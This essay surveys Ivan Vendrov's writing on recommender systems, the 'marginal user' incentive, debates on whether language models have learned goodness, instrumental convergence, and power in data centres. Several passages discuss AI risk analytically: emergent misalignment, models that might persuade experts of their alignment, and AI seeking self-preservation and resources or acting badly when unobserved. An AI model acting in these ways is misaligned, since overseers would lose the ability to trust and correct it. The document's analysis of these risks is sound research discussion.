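Stray, Vendrov and colleagues called the common method "values engineering". Designers notice and name a problem, have people label examples of it, and train a classifier on the labels. They then adjust the recommender to show users more or less of what the classifier detects. The method had worked for a variety of problems, but only one at a time and often after a problem was widespread. Fixing one problem can also create another. For example, optimizing for time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. And since designers choose which problems to name, their own concerns and moral views come first.

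The authors looked to AI alignment research for something better and proposed four directions:

1. **Measures of alignment.** Researchers would agree on standard tests for each kind of recommender, drawing on the well-being surveys that governments already use. This is the closest the authors came to answering the Netflix engineer, though they left open which measures to choose.
2. **Participation.** The people a system affects would help design it. In one project, a food-donation service built a model of the preferences of its drivers, donors, recipients and staff. The models then voted on who should get each delivery, under a rule that awards points according to rank. The researchers reported a better distribution of food, and participants thought the new system fairer.
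3. **Interactive learning.** Users would correct the recommender as they went along, instead of leaving it to infer their values from clicks. Preference elicitation is one tool for this. A later prototype, in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), re-ranks a Twitter feed with weights taken from the user's answers to a questionnaire about values.
4. **Informed, deliberate judgement.** The recommender would aim for what people endorse after reflection. The authors' example was again a monthly summary of use, which users would study before rating how well it matched their goals.

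All four would give companies better information about what users want. They do less to explain why a company would use it.

### The marginal user

Vendrov took up that question in *The Tyranny of the Marginal User*, an essay he published on *Nothing Human* in 2023. It begins with OkCupid, a dating site where people used to write long profiles, answer hundreds of questions about themselves and read one another's answers. By 2023 it worked much like Tinder, where users swipe to accept or reject each face they see. Vendrov saw most popular consumer software moving the same way, towards endless feeds and less user control. He wrote that he had watched this happen from inside Google as the company removed features people loved.

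His explanation is that companies earn money from advertising, or become harder to compete with as they grow, so they gain even from users who get little out of the product. Teams therefore try to raise the number of people who open the app each day. Loyal users will mostly open it anyway, so improving it for them barely raises that number. Teams can raise it more by appealing to the marginal user, the next person the app could gain or lose.

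Suppose an app has a million loyal users, and a redesign halves the value each of them gets from it without driving any away. If the redesign also attracts 10,000 people who hardly care about the app, daily use rises by 1%. The company counts that as a success, and its figures do not show the loss to the original users.

Vendrov named the marginal user Marl. Marl is impatient, dislikes any complexity and never opens the settings. Even a small "see less like this" button takes up space that could have held something eye-catching, so when the company tests the button, daily use falls and the company removes it. Marl can also be a state of mind, such as that of anyone scrolling half-awake in bed.

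Vendrov gave a different answer in 2019. When a reader of the first essay suggested that advertising might be the obstacle, he replied that research was more of a bottleneck than incentives. He believed that most companies, given a well-tested measure of alignment, would optimise for it even if that meant some loss of short-term growth. He also remarked that 99% of Facebook's users never touch a switch in the settings, so users like Marl were already part of his argument, as a problem for designers to solve. In the 2023 account, designers are building for Marl, and a better measure would change little unless the company had a reason to optimise for it instead of daily use.

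The mechanism is at least coherent. *eternalizing septembers*, a note on platform economics, contains a simple model in which a profit-maximising service has reason to keep bringing in newcomers at the expense of its established community. It is less clear that real companies are this constrained. People spent more time on X under the alternative rankings that Stray, Baker and colleagues tested, so X was apparently missing a change that would have served its own interests. Milli and colleagues also cite a workshop at which experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. Both findings fit Vendrov's earlier view better than his later one.

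The most serious objection comes from a company that makes a personal development app, which accepted Vendrov's description of Marl and decided to build for him. Inverted Passion's *Making a product that Marl loves* argues that everyone is Marl for most of the day, because thinking takes effort and people save it for things like work. Enthusiasts who will put in that effort are a tiny market, and a company can survive on them only by charging high prices. If so, software now suits most people as they are most of the time, rather than abandoning its users for a careless minority, and the old OkCupid suited only a few.

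One reply, based on the idea of extrapolated volition, is that what people do when tired may not be what they would choose after some thought. But someone still has to pay for the software they would choose. A subscription does not guarantee such software, because a flat fee brings in the same amount from a devoted customer as from an indifferent one. One reader of the 2019 essay recalled that Netflix had once focused on predicting customers' film ratings, which made good films much easier to find. Netflix later moved to other metrics, and the reader had not seen many people notice the loss.

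## Essays and conversations on cooperation, trust and AI

The marginal user essay describes companies that each act sensibly and together leave many people with worse software. Escaping this situation takes cooperation, the subject of much of Vendrov's later writing. He shares the newsletter *Nothing Human* with Andrew Rose. Vendrov's author note in its entry on Reletter, a newsletter directory, includes the phrase "Trying to solve coordination". Reletter does not match posts to authors, but Vendrov's page on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI risk, lists several of the essays as his, including *The Transformer and the Hash*. Crazy Wisdom, a podcast that interviewed him, gives his X handle as @IvanVendrov.

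### Whether language models have learned to be good

In 2026 Vendrov recorded three conversations about "emergent wisdom" in language models, which roughly means wisdom that arises from training without anyone designing it in. His first guest was David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who has directed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. The second was Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, and the third was Richard Ngo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. The conversations continued a dispute that had begun in writing.

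In January 2026, davidad and Alfour debated whether language models had discovered what goodness is, in *Dialogue: Is There a Natural Abstraction of Good?* A natural abstraction is a concept, such as "tree" plausibly is, that very different learners would all arrive at because it summarises the world efficiently. Davidad thinks goodness is a natural abstraction too. He believes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what goodness is.

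Until about 2012, Davidad thought that an AI better than people at every kind of thinking would also be better at morality. He later took AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself and learned nothing about human values, as strong evidence that strategic and moral ability are separable. He still thinks so, but he now believes that the most efficient way to build a strategically capable system is to have it learn nearly all human concepts and find more coherent versions of them. Since those concepts include moral ones, this approach would make it much easier to get the system to behave well.

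In *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, davidad bases his proposed mechanism on research on emergent misalignment. This research found that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated ways, as if its bad traits were tied together. If good traits are tied together too, training a model to be good in some respects may make it good in others. Davidad also expects good AIs to form a defensive coalition, while each rogue AI will be "rogue in its own way" and so have more trouble finding allies. He puts the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. The research on emergent misalignment complicates his optimism, though, because it also shows that very little training can be enough to make a model behave badly in many ways.

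Alfour replied that human morality fails badly outside familiar situations. He said that anyone who had really discovered goodness should be able to say which constitutions would be strictly better than others, how to deal with abortion and embryo selection, and what an entity with power over everyone else should do. He thought language models were not much help with these questions.

Davidad agreed that most people have not grasped goodness, and did not claim to have fully grasped it himself. This makes his claim harder to check, because people who only partly understand goodness will struggle to tell a wise model from one that has learned to sound wise. Alfour's tests also have a weakness, since decent people disagree about abortion and a good agent might have no answer that satisfies them all. His question about unlimited power is the most relevant, because an AI that kept improving itself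 might gain such power, and a model's conduct in ordinary conversation is weak evidence of how it would use it.

### Vendrov's dilemma

In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, a collection of his brief LessWrong posts, Vendrov called the written exchange strange and under-discussed. He thought davidad understood the dangers of AI better than almost anyone, yet davidad seemed to have changed his mind mostly by talking to language models for thousands of hours. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher known for exploring unusual model behaviour, seemed to have reached a similar view in a similar way. Both held that existing benchmarks capture goodness poorly, so people have to experience it by interacting with a model.

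Vendrov saw two possibilities, and found both fascinating. If davidad and Janus are wrong, Claude models have persuaded experts that they would stay aligned however powerful they became, a property those experts used to consider nearly impossible. The field should then keep a reserve of safety researchers who do not talk to models, as davidad himself recommends. If davidad is right, technical alignment is "basically solved", and the remaining work would be to scale up the good models quickly, help them coordinate and hobble the bad ones.

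Several readers thought the most likely explanation was somewhere in between. Talking to models might give some evidence that they will stay aligned, but davidad might be giving it too much weight. Current models might also behave well because alignment researchers worked hard on them, which would be a reason to continue that work. Another reader thought davidad was claiming only a better starting point. That reading is closer to the introduction to a companion dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions in davidad's understanding*, which describes him as hopeful that further improvement will "more likely than not" keep some models aligned. If self-improvement had a 60% chance of going well, there would still be a 40% risk of failure.

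Vendrov accepted much of this. He said people shouldn't trust his summary as a fair account of davidad's position, and added davidad's own words to the post. He did not expect conclusive evidence for either possibility, so "alignment researchers can't go home". He was still surprised that the field had reached a point where such a claim was plausible at all.

The disagreement is partly about what long conversations with a model can reveal. One commenter suggested that people who spend months with a pleasant companion come to find betrayal unthinkable, whether or not the companion deserves their trust. A model might also be sincerely nice but have a slightly wrong goal, which would do little harm in a chat but a great deal if the model ran important institutions. Another commenter expected future systems to differ in kind from current ones, and compared trusting current models to being satisfied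 with a well-behaved hindbrain just before the prefrontal cortex evolved.

Selection is also a problem. One reader recalled that Janus had chosen or amplified a substantial share of the model outputs the reader had ever seen, and decided to stop reading Janus. Others worried about staff at AI companies, who talk to models all day among colleagues doing the same, and whose internal models may be more persuasive than the public ones. Janus's defenders said that Janus's immersion in models had led to original observations that other researchers missed. A sceptic asked for results that an outsider could recognise, such as better software or art, and had seen few.

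Because davidad and Janus seem to have reached their views in the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be. A better test would give models a chance to gain by acting badly when they have no reason to think anyone is watching.

Vendrov had already written about beliefs that help people without being true. *Unbendable Arm as Test Case for Religious Belief* starts from a demonstration in which a person imagines a beam of light running through their outstretched arm, which then seems harder to bend. Vendrov doesn't think the beam exists, but he suspects that imagining it stops people from tensing the wrong muscles, and that some religious beliefs correct common mental mistakes in a similar way. Trust in a language model could also help people in this way. Some LessWrong users report better results when they treat Claude considerately, which could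 be true even if the model doesn't understand goodness.

### Whether capable AI needs fixed goals

Vendrov has also questioned instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources, avoid shutdown and keep their goals from changing. This idea is a standard reason for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. On LessWrong, Vendrov asked whether it was "just plain false", citing Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's work on novelty search. A simulated robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit of a maze may get stuck in a dead end beside the exit, while one rewarded only for doing something new may get out. Vendrov suggested that if such searches reliably win, they will outcompete agents that pursue stable, consistent goals.

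Consistency here means following the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a set of rules for rational choice that rule out preferences a trader could exploit. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. A trader could charge a dollar for each swap and return the original fruit after three, leaving the person three dollars poorer. Economists call this kind of exploitation a Dutch book.

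One commenter replied that Lehman and Stanley had compared novelty search with methods that cannot plan ahead, whereas an agent that can plan will seek novelty on purpose, because new information helps it make better choices. Vendrov's own research on choosing questions for users relied on the same principle. Another commenter argued that if disorderly searches work better, a consistent agent can use them as tools. Vendrov doubted that such an agent could keep control of a process superior to itself, and thought it would more likely dissolve into that process. He added that successful organisms, from bacteria to humans, are easy to exploit with Dutch books, so evolution has not favoured perfect consistency so far.

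A stronger reply to his argument was that the drives that make AI dangerous, such as self-preservation and wanting resources, don't depend on consistency. Vendrov's own examples support this, because humans have inconsistent preferences and still fight to survive and accumulate wealth. An AI could do the same, so his argument weakens the case for expecting AI to have fixed goals much more than the case for expecting it to be dangerous.

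He had made a related argument in an earlier comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. In the comment, listed in *All of Ivan Vendrov's Comments + Replies*, he disputed the premise that training favours networks that search internally through possible plans. He argued that such search is not the most efficient way to perform modern tasks on modern architectures, so gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, should not select for it. His argument is less reassuring now that language models can write out several plans and compare them before acting, whether or not the network searches internally.

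Some researchers hoped that developers would supervise each step of an AI's work instead of rewarding only the final result, so that people could understand what every part was doing. In another comment on the same page, Vendrov doubted that this would last, because anyone running such a system would face strong pressure to optimise all of it for results. David Schneider-Joseph replied that systems trained only on results may misbehave in unfamiliar situations, which gives their owners a selfish reason to care about the process. That reason is weaker when the harm falls on other people or takes years to appear.

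Vendrov also thought it reasonably likely that a company led and controlled by its founders would be the one to deploy AGI, and that the founders' personalities and ideological commitments would then help predict its behaviour. A commenter named Ray concluded that keeping founders in charge longer was probably slightly better for alignment. Even if that is right, founder control leaves a great deal of power with very few people.

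None of these essays and conversations includes a probability of disaster that is clearly Vendrov's own. The 20% and 80% estimates on his Alignment Forum page appear to be other people's replies to his question about someone's 60% estimate.

### The Transformer and the hash

Vendrov's *The Transformer and the Hash* (2025) is about power within data centres. In its acknowledgements, he thanks David Holz, Midjourney's founder, for persuading him to return to AI research. He thought he had left the field forever on a sleepless night in early 2023, when he first grasped where the technology was heading. His Anthropic memoir covers the months around that night.

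The essay argues that data centres increasingly govern the world. Their computations determine which articles people see, which emails go to spam, and whether a chatbot flatters users or challenges their misconceptions. Political scientists therefore need to ask who decides which programs run in a data centre and which data those programs can use.

Vendrov describes two opposing forces, one of which he names after the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Its attention mechanism lets the model draw directly on any part of its input, and such models improve with more data and computing power. Vendrov also sees the drive to "let information flow" in companies that trained on pirated books and in a 2025 proposal to stop American states and towns from enforcing their own AI regulations. The House of Representatives passed the proposal, but the Senate removed it.

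Cryptography is the opposing force. A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed size. The same data always gives the same number, but recovering unpredictable data from its hash is impractical. A website can therefore store only a hash of each password and, at login, check whether what the user types has the same hash. Cryptography lets people spend pennies on protection that a billion-dollar data centre cannot break, at least until someone finds a much faster attack.

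The essay then compares two existing forms of government inside data centres. It describes Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers, as an absolute monarchy with liberal policies. Amazon could read or delete anything, but it lets almost anyone who pays run almost any program. Google and most other large consumer companies practise what Vendrov calls "technocratic Leninism". Users have no direct control over their data, and engineers, with product managers as their commissars, decide what will serve users best. Vendrov considers this much less objectionable than historical Leninism because people can leave, though he says the companies try hard to stop them.

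Vendrov's alternative is a digital Switzerland. In the physical world, power grows with the number of people a state commands, so large societies usually absorb small ones unless mountains or sea protect them. Cryptography could give small groups similar protection while still letting them trade. The essay relies on trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to read.

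Vendrov's plan for a digital Switzerland is weakest where users have to trust the data centre and its hardware. People want data centres to process their data, but ordinary encryption protects a file only until a program has to read it. A sealed chip solves this, but users have to trust its manufacturer. Vendrov admits that a data centre's owner could still install a physical backdoor or refuse to run a program at all. He therefore also wants contract law, a free press that amplifies whistleblowers, and careful vetting of who may enter the building, so the digital Switzerland would depend on many of the same institutions as a physical one.

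The division into two forces is also too simple. Vendrov wondered whether there could be a "smart membrane" between complete openness and complete closure, and said he hadn't seen one. A reader suggested a social network in which people can find others' posts only by searching with a post of their own. The network would use embeddings to match posts, so people would mainly find others with something similar to say. This would limit what users learn about one another, but the network's operator could still read everything. Zero-knowledge proofs are closer to a smart membrane, because they let a person prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing a date of birth. The essay mentions them only as something built from hashes.

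The essay also treats capitalism and AI as one continuing process, the theme of another Vendrov essay, *Meditations on Machinic Desire*. He argues that Western culture broke up close family networks, which allowed people to cooperate on a larger scale and so to conquer the world. AI companies are now removing barriers to data in much the same way. *All That Is Human Will Evaporate*, a review of *The Alien Capital*, which has a similar thesis, accepts that capitalism shows some of these tendencies but calls it premature to conclude that humanity has become redundant. Vendrov does not draw that conclusion, and his example of the Senate vote shows that a legislature could still stop the process at least once.

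### Cooperation without a single ruler

The essay ends with two stranger proposals. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler imagined a data centre run as a market, in which small programs pay for the computing they use and charge one another for services. Competition should favour modular programs that people can understand, unlike one giant model. Vendrov would like someone to fund this lavishly but doesn't like markets enough to do it himself. Roman Yampolskiy proposed giving every person a private simulated universe, while robots guard the computers forever. Vendrov expects this to fail because no one can keep conflict out of the physical world permanently, but he likes the idea of property rights secure enough to give people less to fight over.

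Vendrov says he often rolls dice when he cannot settle an inner conflict, because it feels fair to him. He credits Ngo with a theory that this procedure, known as random dictatorship, has uniquely good properties as a fallback when negotiation fails or takes too much time or effort. In a group, it means drawing one member at random and letting that person choose. Nobody gains by lying about what they want, because a person's stated preference matters only if they are drawn. But an extremist may be drawn, so the method suits small, repeated decisions better than irreversible ones.

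Vendrov said he was betting on organic alignment, an approach to AI whose name he associates with the company Softmax. *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup* describes a ten-person company in San Francisco that Shear founded with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. Its founders believe that the same general principles govern ant colonies, human teams and the cells of a body. According to Softmax's *scaling alignment*, organic alignment occurs when individuals who depend on one another come to share the goal of helping the whole group flourish. The company wants to bring this about among people and AIs together, whereas alignment usually means making AI serve what people want. Vendrov has listed "alignment" among the words whose meaning people fight over, and asked when it is better to give way.

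Vendrov's proposed Applied Organic Alignment Lab was meant to explore how to put such ideas into practice. Tethics & Chill presented it as an attempt to think beyond personal assistants, bots and AI overlords. Its questions included how people could integrate AI into society and the biosphere if AI is a new and alien form of life, which institutions would help, and whether AI could support a "wholesome intelligent social fabric". About sixty people attended the breakfast where Vendrov asked for feedback. It is unclear whether the lab ever opened.

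The comparison with living things raises a difficulty for such a lab. The cells of a body cooperate largely because they share nearly all their genes and cannot survive for long apart. People and AI systems share no genes, and their dependence on each other may not last. If AI becomes able to run its own power stations and chip factories, it will need people much less than they need it.
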